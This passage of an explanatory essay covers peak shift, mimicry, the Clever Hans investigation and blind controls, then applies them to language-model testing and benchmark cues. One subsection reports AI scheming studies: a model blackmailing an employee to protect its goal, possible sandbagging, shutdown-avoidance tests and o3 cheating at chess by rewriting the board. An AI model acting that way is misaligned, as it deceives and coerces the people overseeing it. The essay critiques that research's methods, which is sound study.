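The same model can also apply to eggs. Gulls offered two grey dummies generally chose the lighter one, just as animals tend to respond more to the louder of two sounds. A larger egg also stimulates more of the eye, which might explain why birds prefer larger eggs. For the plovers, Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the normal egg as *s*⁺ and the sand or gravel around it as *s*⁻. The egg that draws the strongest response should then be one that exaggerates the differences between an egg and the ground, as black speckles on white do.

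*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a later review of such findings, reports similar patterns in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses. It finds no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality. If a change only redistributes stimulation among the receptors, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there, but if the change increases stimulation, some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than the familiar one. Exaggerating brightness, loudness or size is therefore more likely to have a very large effect than exaggerating hue.

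This is good evidence that the two effects follow the same pattern, but weaker evidence that the same mechanism produces them. The review suggests that the shared pattern may come from either general properties of nervous systems or a limited range of evolutionary strategies for dealing with new stimuli. Natural selection could have produced similar curves in a fish and a bird through different nerve circuits.

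Laboratory experimenters also know which stimulus went unrewarded, whereas researchers studying a wild bird have to guess, and a guess made after seeing the preference can be fitted to almost any result. The plover explanation can at least be tested. It implies that plovers should choose a normal egg over a plain one that matches the ground, and the plain one over a dark egg with light speckles. Koehler and Zagarus tested neither prediction, and Ghirlanda and Enquist call their own conclusion provisional. Zebra finches are a stronger case because the relevant experience is easier to identify. Young males learn to recognise the sexes from their parents, and Vos found that they later prefer a beak colour shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's.

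The overlap model also has known failures. Tilted lines that cross at the same centre share a small patch of receptors at every angle, so the model does not produce the smooth gradient that animals show. In the simple form given here, it cannot represent an animal that responds to a light or a tone alone but not to both together. It also cannot fully explain why an animal that has already learned about a light learns little about a tone added later. Like Spence's theory, it adds the effects of two rewarded stimuli, and it fits Kalish and Guttman's results only because its values stand for relative rather than absolute responses.

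Some supernormal preferences may have other origins. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the thin red stick matches a parent's bill as a newly hatched chick sees it from the floor of the nest. Later tests provided little support for this idea, but some evidence that the chicks' response to the stick reflected a preference for food with similar features.

In *Generalization of color by chickens*, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones observed peak shift in chicks trained with rewarded and unrewarded colours, and proposed a Bayesian model that treats generalisation as a matter of probabilities. The general idea can be illustrated by letting the two bell curves from the worked example describe how often rewarded and unrewarded objects appear at each position, with the two kinds equally common overall. The odds that an object at *x* is rewarded are then exp(*x* + ½) to 1, which gives a probability of about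 62% at *x* = 0 and about 82% at *x* = 1. Preferring the more extreme object is therefore a sensible inference, because that object is less likely to be unrewarded. However, the probability in this version keeps rising with *x*. To explain why animals eventually stop responding, the model would need to include the chance that a very unusual object belongs to neither kind.

### When a partial match is good enough

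Responding to a partial match can pay if misleading objects are rare and closer inspection is expensive. Suppose that a cue misleads an animal in a share *p* of its encounters, that each mistake costs *L*, and that checking the object properly costs *k* every time but prevents all mistakes. Relying on the cue is cheaper as long as

*pL* < *k*.

If one encounter in a hundred is misleading and each mistake loses an animal 10 units, relying on the cue loses it 0.1 units per encounter on average, so a check that uses 0.2 units is not worth making. If misleading objects become five times as common, the average loss rises to 0.5 units and the check becomes worthwhile. An experimenter who puts a dummy on a nest makes misleading encounters more common without giving the bird's behaviour time to adjust. Herring gulls, unlike some other species, seem to be under little pressure to recognise their eggs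 precisely, so their odd preferences probably do them little harm.

People can create exaggerated cues by accident. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian beetle were trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles covered in small glass bumps. Other species exploit such cues. A cuckoo chick's begging calls resemble those of a whole brood of reed warblers, so its foster parents bring it more food.

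Mimicry is a natural test of how closely an imitation has to match. A Batesian mimic is a harmless species that gains protection by resembling a harmful one. Many flies that mimic wasps, for example, resemble them only roughly. If predators inspected the flies closely, they would eat the poor mimics and leave the good ones, so the resemblance should improve over generations. Peak shift complicates this, because a bird that has learned to eat flies and avoid wasps might be most wary of an insect that looks even less like a fly than a wasp does.

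One explanation for rough mimics is that predators sort their prey by a few prominent features. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, Kikuchi and colleagues (2019) tested when this happens by having 45 student volunteers hunt artificial prey in a computer game. Each prey item had a colour and a shape, one of which always showed whether the prey was good to eat. The other trait had only two versions, and prey with the favourable version was good 78% of the time. The experimenters varied which trait was reliable so that a general preference for colour or shape could not explain the results.

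The volunteers first hunted on a grid of 36 prey, where they could attack up to 18 and saw the result each time. A bad item took away twice as many points of "life" as a good one added. They then played a test round with no feedback and the same prey for everyone. Under this scoring, attacking everything with the favourable version of the less reliable trait would gain an average of 0.78 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.34 points per attack, compared with 1 point for a player who had learned the reliable trait.

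When the reliable trait also had just two versions, the players used it almost exclusively. Its good version multiplied the odds of attack by about 29, while the good version of the 78% cue multiplied them by only about 1.3. With four versions to learn, the players used the reliable trait less, and with eight they relied more on the 78% cue. The greater variety of prey made the accurate rule harder to learn, and the players accepted more mistakes in return for a simpler rule.

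In two further experiments, one good type and one bad type were much more common than the rest. When the reliable trait had eight versions, players used it more than they had when all types were equally common. They mostly attacked the abundant good type and ignored everything else. With four versions, the uneven numbers made no clear difference. Rough mimics should therefore do best where there are many kinds of prey and none is a safe and plentiful alternative.

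The game does not show whether the players couldn't remember all the versions or avoided the risk of trying unfamiliar prey. With at most 18 attacks for eight versions, they had few chances to learn each one. Students also learn faster than many animals, so eight shapes in a game can't be translated into a number of insect species in a meadow.

Experiments with real predators are harder because they require insects that do not exist. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) blended three-dimensional images of flies and wasps and printed the results in full colour. This let them fill the gaps between living species and change colour, size, shape and pattern separately, much as Baerends had done with eggs. They then tested how predators responded to the printed insects.

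Birds learned to tell the insects apart very well, even when the differences were subtle. They used colour and size better than shape and pattern, so a mimic with the wrong stripes would be safer than one with the wrong colour. In the experiments, inaccurate mimics got no special protection from looking a little like several harmful species at once. Some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, were worse than birds at telling the insects apart. A rough mimic may therefore survive because of which predators hunt it, so its survival is poor evidence that the local birds cannot distinguish it from a wasp.

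A bird that can learn a distinction may not use it every time it feeds. Taylor and colleagues measured what birds could learn when they had a reason to tell the printed insects apart. The players in Kikuchi and colleagues' study could presumably tell all eight versions of the reliable trait apart, but they based most of their choices on the simpler cue.

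## How animal researchers rule out unintended cues

Researchers who build a dummy choose which features the animal will see. In other experiments, the people running the test can give away the answer without knowing it, so nobody knows which cues to remove. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

### The Clever Hans investigation

Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him much as teachers teach children. Hans tapped out numbers with a front hoof, and because numbers could stand for letters, dates and musical notes, he also appeared to spell, follow the calendar and recognise notes. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none. Deliberate trickery also seemed unlikely because Hans answered other people when von Osten was away.

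Onlookers suspected that the horse was responding to von Osten's hat, a hand moving in a pocket full of carrots, the questioner's smell or even rays from the human brain, as Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans*, his book on the investigation. Pfungst, who ran the experiments with Stumpf's help, first varied whether anyone present knew the answer, instead of testing these theories one at a time. A horse that depended on any kind of signal from the questioner would fail when nobody knew the total, but one that could add would still answer correctly.

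To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. They repeated each problem after they had learned the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial throughout the investigation, so that a tired or unsettled horse would do badly in both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
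|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans once got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner did not know the answers. His keeper was present, though, and knew which weekdays those four dates fell on. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either. Other spectators' knowledge rarely helped him. When twenty people watched and everyone except the questioner knew the answers, Hans got only 2 of 21 right. He seems to have responded only to people he was used to working with or who regularly fed him.

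Pfungst next fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square, which hid the questioner but let Hans hear him. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst counted another 11 trials separately because Hans had strained to look round the blinders and might have seen the questioner.

Those doubtful trials mattered more in earlier tests with smaller blinders. Hans scored 24% in the 25 trials with the questioner hidden and 72% in the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as hidden, which gives a combined score of about 53% and makes it look as if Hans often answered correctly without seeing anyone. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* mistakenly gives 6%, Hans's score in the vision test with larger blinders, as his score when von Osten did not know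 the answers.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements. Observers with stopwatches confirmed that the questioner's head usually moved before the horse's foot did, although the order was less clear with von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

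Pfungst got stronger evidence by making the movements on purpose than by watching them. He started Hans tapping in 29 of 30 trials by lowering his head slightly. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Hans also tapped faster when the questioner leaned further forward. Von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number, so Hans sped up for large numbers, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence.

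Pfungst then took the horse's place in the laboratory. He asked 25 people to think of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them. None knew the purpose of the experiment, but all except two made the same involuntary movements, usually of less than a millimetre. With practice he could stop at numbers as high as 96. Almost any questioner, not only von Osten, might therefore have given the cue.

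Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither read nor count. His tests show only that Hans did not use these abilities to answer. Even a horse that could count a little would not have needed to, because he could stop tapping when the questioner's head moved.

### Keeping the experimenter from giving the answer

An experiment is blind when the people in it lack information that could influence the result. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that many animal studies are still not blind. He had just reviewed a manuscript in which one person set up each trial, presented the choices, watched the animal and recorded its response. Someone in that position knows the correct answer and usually hopes the animal will choose it, since a positive result helps with publication, grants and jobs.

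Some papers state that the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave the animal no feedback. Beran argues that nobody can be sure of this, and Hans's questioners would also have said they gave him no cues. He also objects to researchers who defend a method because others use it with children, since children can pick up cues too. Errors from cueing can persist because many of these studies test only a few animals and other laboratories rarely repeat the work.

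The simplest protection is a barrier between the experimenter and the animal. The Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which the psychologist Harry Harlow helped to develop in the 1930s, let an experimenter watch a monkey without being seen. Computers can go further by presenting the choices and scoring the responses. As a graduate student, Beran handed out treats to chimpanzees that were matching numerals to dots on a screen. He was told never to look at the screen while they worked, so he learned whether they were right only when the computer played a tone or a buzz.

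When a person has to be in the room, two people can divide the work. One prepares the trial but does not see the response, and the other records it without knowing which response is correct. If this is impractical, Beran asks researchers to run at least some sessions in which cueing cannot happen and to check whether the animal does as well in them.

Cueing also matters outside the laboratory. Beran cites an experiment by Lit and colleagues with dogs trained to find drugs or explosives. Handlers who wrongly believed a place contained the scent reported more alerts there. Beran concludes that the handlers' beliefs changed what the dogs did. But the handlers reported the alerts themselves, so they may partly have seen what they expected. An observer who didn't know where the scent was supposed to be could help separate the two explanations.

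An animal may still ignore a cue that is available to it. Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* with 69 pet dogs, which chose between two pots while their owners sat behind them. Both pots always contained food, so its smell could not favour either one. In three of the four groups, an experimenter pointed at one of the pots. Some owners wore a blindfold and earphones, some believed the dog should follow the pointing, and some believed the food was in the other pot and the dog should find it by smell.

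The dogs followed the pointing to a similar extent in all three groups. In the fourth group, nobody pointed, but the experimenter told the owners which pot supposedly held the food. Their dogs chose at random. The owners had been told not to influence their dogs, so either they gave no cues or the dogs ignored them. In a second experiment, the researchers asked owners to steer their dogs, and the dogs tended to go where the owners wanted, though less so when the experimenter had pointed the other way. In a similar earlier study, researchers had discarded nearly 19% of their trials because people had made mistakes that might have guided the dogs. Schmidjell and colleagues note that this may have been unnecessary, since nobody had checked whether the mistakes affected the dogs' choices.

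### Cues inside the stimulus

Some cues are part of the stimulus, so a barrier or a computer cannot remove them. For example, a monkey that has to tell pictures apart by their number of dots could use the amount of dark area instead. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) uses Brannon and Terrace's 2000 study of macaques to show how removing one such cue can introduce another.

If every dot is the same size, a picture with more dots has more dark area. Brannon and Terrace therefore changed the size of the dots so that monkeys could not infer the number from the total area. But if the total area is always 36 square centimetres, four dots must cover 9 each and nine dots must cover 4 each, so a monkey could look for smaller dots instead. To prevent this, the researchers varied the size of the dots almost at random in another set of pictures. They used seven sets in all, each meant to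 block a different way of solving the task without number.

The experiment uses seven sets partly because no single set can hold every feature constant while the number of dots changes. If the total area stays the same, for example, the combined length of the dots' outlines grows with the square root of their number, so nine round dots have 1.5 times as much outline as four. A rule based on area will fail on one set and a rule based on dot size on another, so a monkey that did well on all seven without using number would need a different trick for each. Number is therefore the more likely explanation, although the sets rule out only the tricks the experimenters thought of.

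Some animals solve a matching task by remembering what to do with each picture. In this task, the animal sees a sample picture and then has to pick the same picture from several choices. Farrer reported in 1967 that chimpanzees did this with more than 90% accuracy after a short delay. Rane and colleagues recount that further control conditions showed the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules for what to choose under particular conditions, rather than learning to look for the same picture.

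The high score did not distinguish these explanations, because 17 correct rules produce the same choices as matching. Researchers can tell them apart by testing the animal with new pictures. An animal that has learned to choose whatever is the same as the sample can do so with a picture it has never seen, but one that has learned a list of rules has no rule for that picture.

In 2008, Bodily and colleagues gave pigeons the matching task and varied the number of stimuli. According to Rane and colleagues, the birds memorised individual cases when the set was small (24 stimuli, for example) but followed the general rule when it was large (up to 768). The task and the type of picture stayed the same, so neither could explain the change. Memorising gets harder as the set grows because every new picture needs its own rule, whereas "choose the same one" covers them all. The volunteers in the artificial-prey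 game also used a simpler rule, though theirs was the less accurate one.

The change that comes with a larger training set may be gradual. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports an experiment in which nutcrackers, members of the crow family, learned to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. Their training set grew in steps from 8 pictures to 1,024, and each doubling improved their success with new pictures by about the same amount. The nutcrackers already showed some ability to apply the rule to new pictures after training with eight, which monkeys and pigeons had not.

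The response a task requires can also affect how an animal learns it. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes two matching experiments in which the response required to the sample picture determined how pigeons learned the task. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007) therefore argue that conclusions about which species can learn abstract concepts depend on the subjects' learning strategy and the test procedure. If a pigeon fails with 24 pictures, the failure shows how it solved that task but doesn't establish that pigeons cannot learn to match.

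### Applying these controls to language models

Rane and colleagues want researchers who test language models to adopt five principles from this work. The first is to design controls as an opponent would, looking for ways a system could succeed without the capacity being tested. The second is to vary the stimuli and see whether the system still succeeds. The third is to study the kinds of errors it makes as well as its overall score. The fourth is to keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it, and to follow Morgan's Canon, which favours simple explanations. The fifth is to choose a task that suits the system, so that it does not fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity.

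Biologists can usefully describe what a behaviour does without knowing what mechanism produces it. Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to pups too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups get older. Researchers can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups have learned. Rane and colleagues suggest similarly saying that a language model has a "functional theory of mind" if it passes tests of reasoning about people's beliefs, until better evidence shows how it arrives at its answers.

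They tried out the principles on transitive inference, the ability to conclude from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. Their only subject was GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In the first experiment they gave it six comparisons linking seven items in a chain, then asked about every pair. They wrote the comparisons either in words or with the symbol ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters.

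The second experiment copied a standard animal task and never stated an order. Seven unrelated words formed a hidden chain, from A to G. GPT-4o saw two neighbouring words at a time, picked one and found out whether it was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on. The researchers repeated each of the six pairs ten times, and the model learned them within three to five trials. They then tested it on words it had never seen together, such as B and F. They left A and G out of these tests because A had always been right and G always wrong, so the model could have answered any pair containing either word without working out the order.

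| Test | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Hidden chain, with feedback only | 40% |

Rane and colleagues treat the 40% as roughly chance, which is 50%. The fall to 78% suggests that the model's knowledge of animals interfered with the information in the prompt. Like people, pigeons and monkeys, GPT-4o also did better on pairs that were further apart in the chain. Rane and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences.

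That conclusion is stronger than the results support. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time with random strings, about which it could know only what the prompt said. The large drop came when the researchers stopped stating an order and left the model to infer one from feedback. Feedback alone does not logically imply an order. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. A system that drew no conclusion about B and F from the feedback would not have made a logical error.

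Animals that pass this kind of task may not be reasoning either. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute between researchers who take success as evidence of reasoning and others who explain it by conditioning. For example, B might gain some of A's value because it appears with A, which always brings a reward. Drake University's *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that were not relying on the rewards associated with each item. Pigeons can apparently pass the test in different ways. If so, passing the hidden chain would have been weak evidence that GPT-4o was reasoning, just as failing it is weak evidence that it was not.

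Some people doubt that methods for studying animals without language suit language models, because these models depend so heavily on language, and on so much data and computing, that comparing them with any animal tells us little. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that the methods already work across very different species. They also argue that tests without language can show whether a model understands something or only sounds as if it does, though they grant that the results may be less interesting than they expect.

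The objection is more convincing against particular tasks than against the principles. Researchers use the hidden chain because they can't tell a pigeon that the items have an order, but they can tell a language model in one sentence. If they leave that sentence out, they may be testing whether the model can infer what the experimenter intends. They can still ask how else a subject could have succeeded, or why else it might have failed, without assuming that it resembles an animal.

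### Ape language and AI scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

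A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers recorded such combinations but did not work out how often apt ones would appear by chance. Herbert Terrace, who hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, later recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analysed them statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make suitable signs. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange with little or no grammar.

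Summerfield and colleagues call the case of the chimpanzee Nim a repeat of Clever Hans. The comparison is sound, because Nim's trainers, like Hans's questioners, gave the answer without meaning to. But they wrongly say that Hans's trainer cued him by breathing out. Pfungst had checked this and found that the questioner's breathing made no difference.

They see similar weaknesses in the scheming research published by mid-2025, including anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes the models have intentions. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects when researchers told it to. The control was an instruction to answer correctly. This comparison shows that instructions changed the answers, but not whether the model was strategically hiding its abilities or doing as it was told.

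In other studies, researchers write an elaborate story in which a model can reach its goal only by doing something wrong. In one, where the story also put the model under heavy pressure, it blackmailed an employee to protect its goal. Such a story can cue the behaviour much as the trainers' prompts cued Nim.

A control for a shutdown test would keep the conflict in the prompt but change the scenario. Summerfield and colleagues imagine asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown order, its behaviour in the shutdown test would be poor evidence that it was trying to avoid shutdown.

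This criticism affects some results more than others. In a study of chess against a powerful program, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim that it often cheated. However, they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as attempted hacks, since these could be bad moves. They also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. The blackmail story shows that a model can produce blackmail when the circumstances push it that way, which may be worrying enough, but it does not show how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

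## How cues enter a benchmark and why models learn them

People who write test questions can give away the answer through their choice of words, just as Clever Hans's questioners did by moving their heads, and they are no more likely to notice. A model could still ignore such a cue and use the ability the test is meant to measure, so we need to look at how models learn to explain why they often don't.

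### Writers' habits

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, the language inference benchmark. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers knew each sentence's label before writing it, so the label could influence the wording.

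Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Denying something is the quickest way to write a false sentence. The result is a reasonable contradiction, but when many workers do the same, negation becomes a cue for contradiction, as it is in MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the name annotation artefacts to cues that enter a dataset through the way people write or label its items.

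Workers had habits for the other labels too. For true sentences (entailments) they often removed detail, writing "animal" for a dog or leaving out a person's gender. For sentences that might be true (neutral) they added a purpose, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Many false sentences mentioned sleeping, which rules out almost anything else a person in a photograph might be doing. Length also differed by label. About half of the sentences with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer were entailments.

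The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. In the neutral example, some puppies were running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most closely tied to entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible. But every worker saw the same example, so nobody knows how many would have written the same way without it.

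Most of these words are rare. The five most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. Yet the wording as a whole let a simple program label about 67% of SNLI's test items correctly without the premises. An editor who checked the items one at a time would miss the problem, because each item can be correct even when the words are unevenly distributed across the labels.

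Cues can also occur in data that nobody wrote, such as medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

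### Wrong options that are easy to spot

A multiple-choice test also needs wrong options, known as distractors, and these can differ from the right answer in ways unrelated to the question. TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja found that familiar exam tricks worked on its original version, which offered several options per question. One trick was to look for the odd one out. Another was to rule out options that paraphrased each other, since two options with the same meaning can't both be the single right answer.

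A version of TruthfulQA released in response has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, which removed the tricks but not every cue. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer by six surface features covering negation, hedging, length and similar properties. A simple statistical classifier using only these features picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Without the count of negative words, its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

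This cue comes mainly from the subject of the test, not from careless writing. When a question is about a misconception, the truthful answer often has to deny something, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. To remove the cue, an author would have to add questions where the true answer affirms something and the false answer denies it.

The cue in HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, is answer length, which is easier to avoid. False answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so the six features separate them almost perfectly. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval.

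Some question formats contain few such cues. In the four-option questions of LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, the question lists numbered statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii", so the options alone reveal little about the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.8% on these questions when it saw only the options, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did no better than chance either, although it scored 51.5% on another set of legal questions from the options alone. The two sets differ in more than format, so format may not explain the whole gap.

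### A test for single words

Most words in a large dataset will be slightly more common under one label than another by luck alone. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to find those whose imbalance is too large for luck to explain. If *n* items contain a word, *p* is the share of them with a particular label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, then

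*z* = (*p* − *p*₀)/√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The numerator is the imbalance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance imbalance among *n* items. Suppose a word occurs in 400 items, half of them contradictions, in a dataset with three equally common labels. Then *p* = 0.5 and *p*₀ = 1/3. The imbalance is 0.167 and its typical size by chance is about 0.024, so *z* ≈ 7.1.

Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 different words from SNLI. With so many tests, some words will look unusual by chance, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. The invented examples below show how the result depends on the imbalance and the number of items.

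| Items containing the word | Share labelled contradiction | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 50% | 7.1 |
| 40,000 | 36% | 11.3 |

The last word has the highest *z* but would be almost useless on its own. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw this word would be right in 36% of those cases, less than three points better than guessing. A high *z* therefore means the imbalance is probably real, but not that it is large.

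Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by a measure that, in a balanced dataset, depends mainly on *p*. This puts words like "nobody", which nearly always come with one label, near the top, and can miss common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. Gardner and colleagues used a different test and found that "for" and "to" were the two words most clearly tied to the neutral label in SNLI, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose.

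Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these weaker cues by giving one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared 50 words with high *z* and 50 with low *z*. The model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. They attribute this to RTE's size, but they also used a different model for it. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they point out, so the model may rely less on the same words in full sentences.

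### Why more data does not remove the cues

Gardner and colleagues argue that a large human-written dataset will almost inevitably contain words that correlate with the label. They start from what they call a competency problem, a task in which no single word by itself carries any information about the label. They then imagine a writer who thinks of items without bias but, whenever a particular word appears with a particular label, discards the item with probability *r* and thinks of another.

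Take film reviews with two labels, positive and negative, and the word "amazing". Of 100 unbiased reviews containing it, 50 would be positive and 50 negative, since a negative review can call a film amazingly dull or say that it was far from amazing. A writer with *r* = 0.2 rejects 10 of the negative ones. That leaves 50 positive and 40 negative reviews, so 55.6% of those with "amazing" are positive. In general the share is

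1/(2 − *r*),

which rises from one half for a writer without bias to 1 for a writer who never puts the word in a negative review.

The number of reviews does not appear in this formula, so collecting more of them the same way leaves the share at 55.6%. But the statistical evidence of the bias gets stronger, with *z* rising from about 1.1 for 100 reviews containing the word to about 11 for 10,000. A model trained on the larger set also has far more evidence from which to learn the same small bias. Consistent with this, Gardner and colleagues found many fewer suspicious words in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset.

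Gardner and colleagues claim only that rejection approximates the result of many kinds of bias; real writers do not work that way. The argument also holds only if the bias persists as the dataset grows. If one writer avoids "amazing" in negative reviews and another avoids it in positive ones, their biases can cancel out. Hiring more writers should therefore help, but not with biases they share, such as those from reading the same instructions.

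The assumption that single words should carry no information is open to dispute. In film reviews, "amazing" usually signals praise, and a company sorting reviews has good reason to use it. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and call the correlation spurious only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion. Whether relying on such a word counts as a heuristic or a shortcut depends on the same difference in purpose.

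### Items written by language models

If many writers dilute each other's habits, a dataset with a single writer should have stronger cues. A benchmark written entirely by one language model is almost exactly such a dataset. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers received and had each write new sentences for a third of the training captions.

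The models repeated words far more than people had. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions and often in the phrase "swimming in a pool", so roughly a third of its 44,500 or so contradictions probably mentioned swimming. In the same number of human-written items, the most frequent give-away word for contradiction was "sleeping", with 1,747 uses. The *z* values are about 159 for "swimming" and 45 for "sleeping". Classifiers given only the hypotheses were therefore right on 86% to 96% of the model-written items, compared with 72% of the human-written ones.

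Some of the models' writing habits probably came from the prompt. "There", the first word of the sample sentence about animals outdoors, became a strong sign of entailment in sentences written by GPT-4 and Mistral, but not in those written by people. Two of the words that signalled neutral sentences in Llama's writing also came from the sample.

Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 sentence pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the human ones, although the wording of its sentences made the labels much easier to guess. The study used older models and added their sentences to the dataset without a quality check. A current model might produce different cues, and a careful team could catch the most obvious ones.

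Multiple-choice questions may have a similar weakness. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by several language models resembled one another but generally differed from those written by people. If people write the correct answers and a model writes the wrong ones, a test-taker might be able to tell them apart by style. MedHallu, for example, pairs conclusions from medical research with false answers written by a model. Namjoo and colleagues separated its true and false answers fairly well with their six features, and considerably better than with length alone.

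### Several rules fit the same data

A dataset can contain a cue that a model never learns to use. To explain how models come to rely on cues, Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model could learn into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, and each smaller set contains only the rules that pass a harder test.

| Kind of rule | Training examples | New examples from the same source | Examples where the cue no longer predicts the answer |
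|---|---|---|---|
| Useless rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted rule | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Works | Works | Works |

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses the example of telling stars from moons. The rule "call it a star if any pixel is white" is useless because both shapes contain white pixels. An overfitted rule relies on accidental details of the training pictures, for instance by memorising each one. Position is the shortcut and shape is the intended rule, and the two give different answers only on test pictures where the shapes appear in new positions.

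Which of the two a network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. These assumptions come partly from the network's design. In the stars and moons experiment, every part of the picture had its own connections, so position was easy to learn. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere, could not have used position in this way, though it might still have counted white pixels.

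Training usually uses gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the model's error, known as the loss, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nothing in this procedure favours the intended rule over another that reduces the loss just as much.

### Simplicity bias

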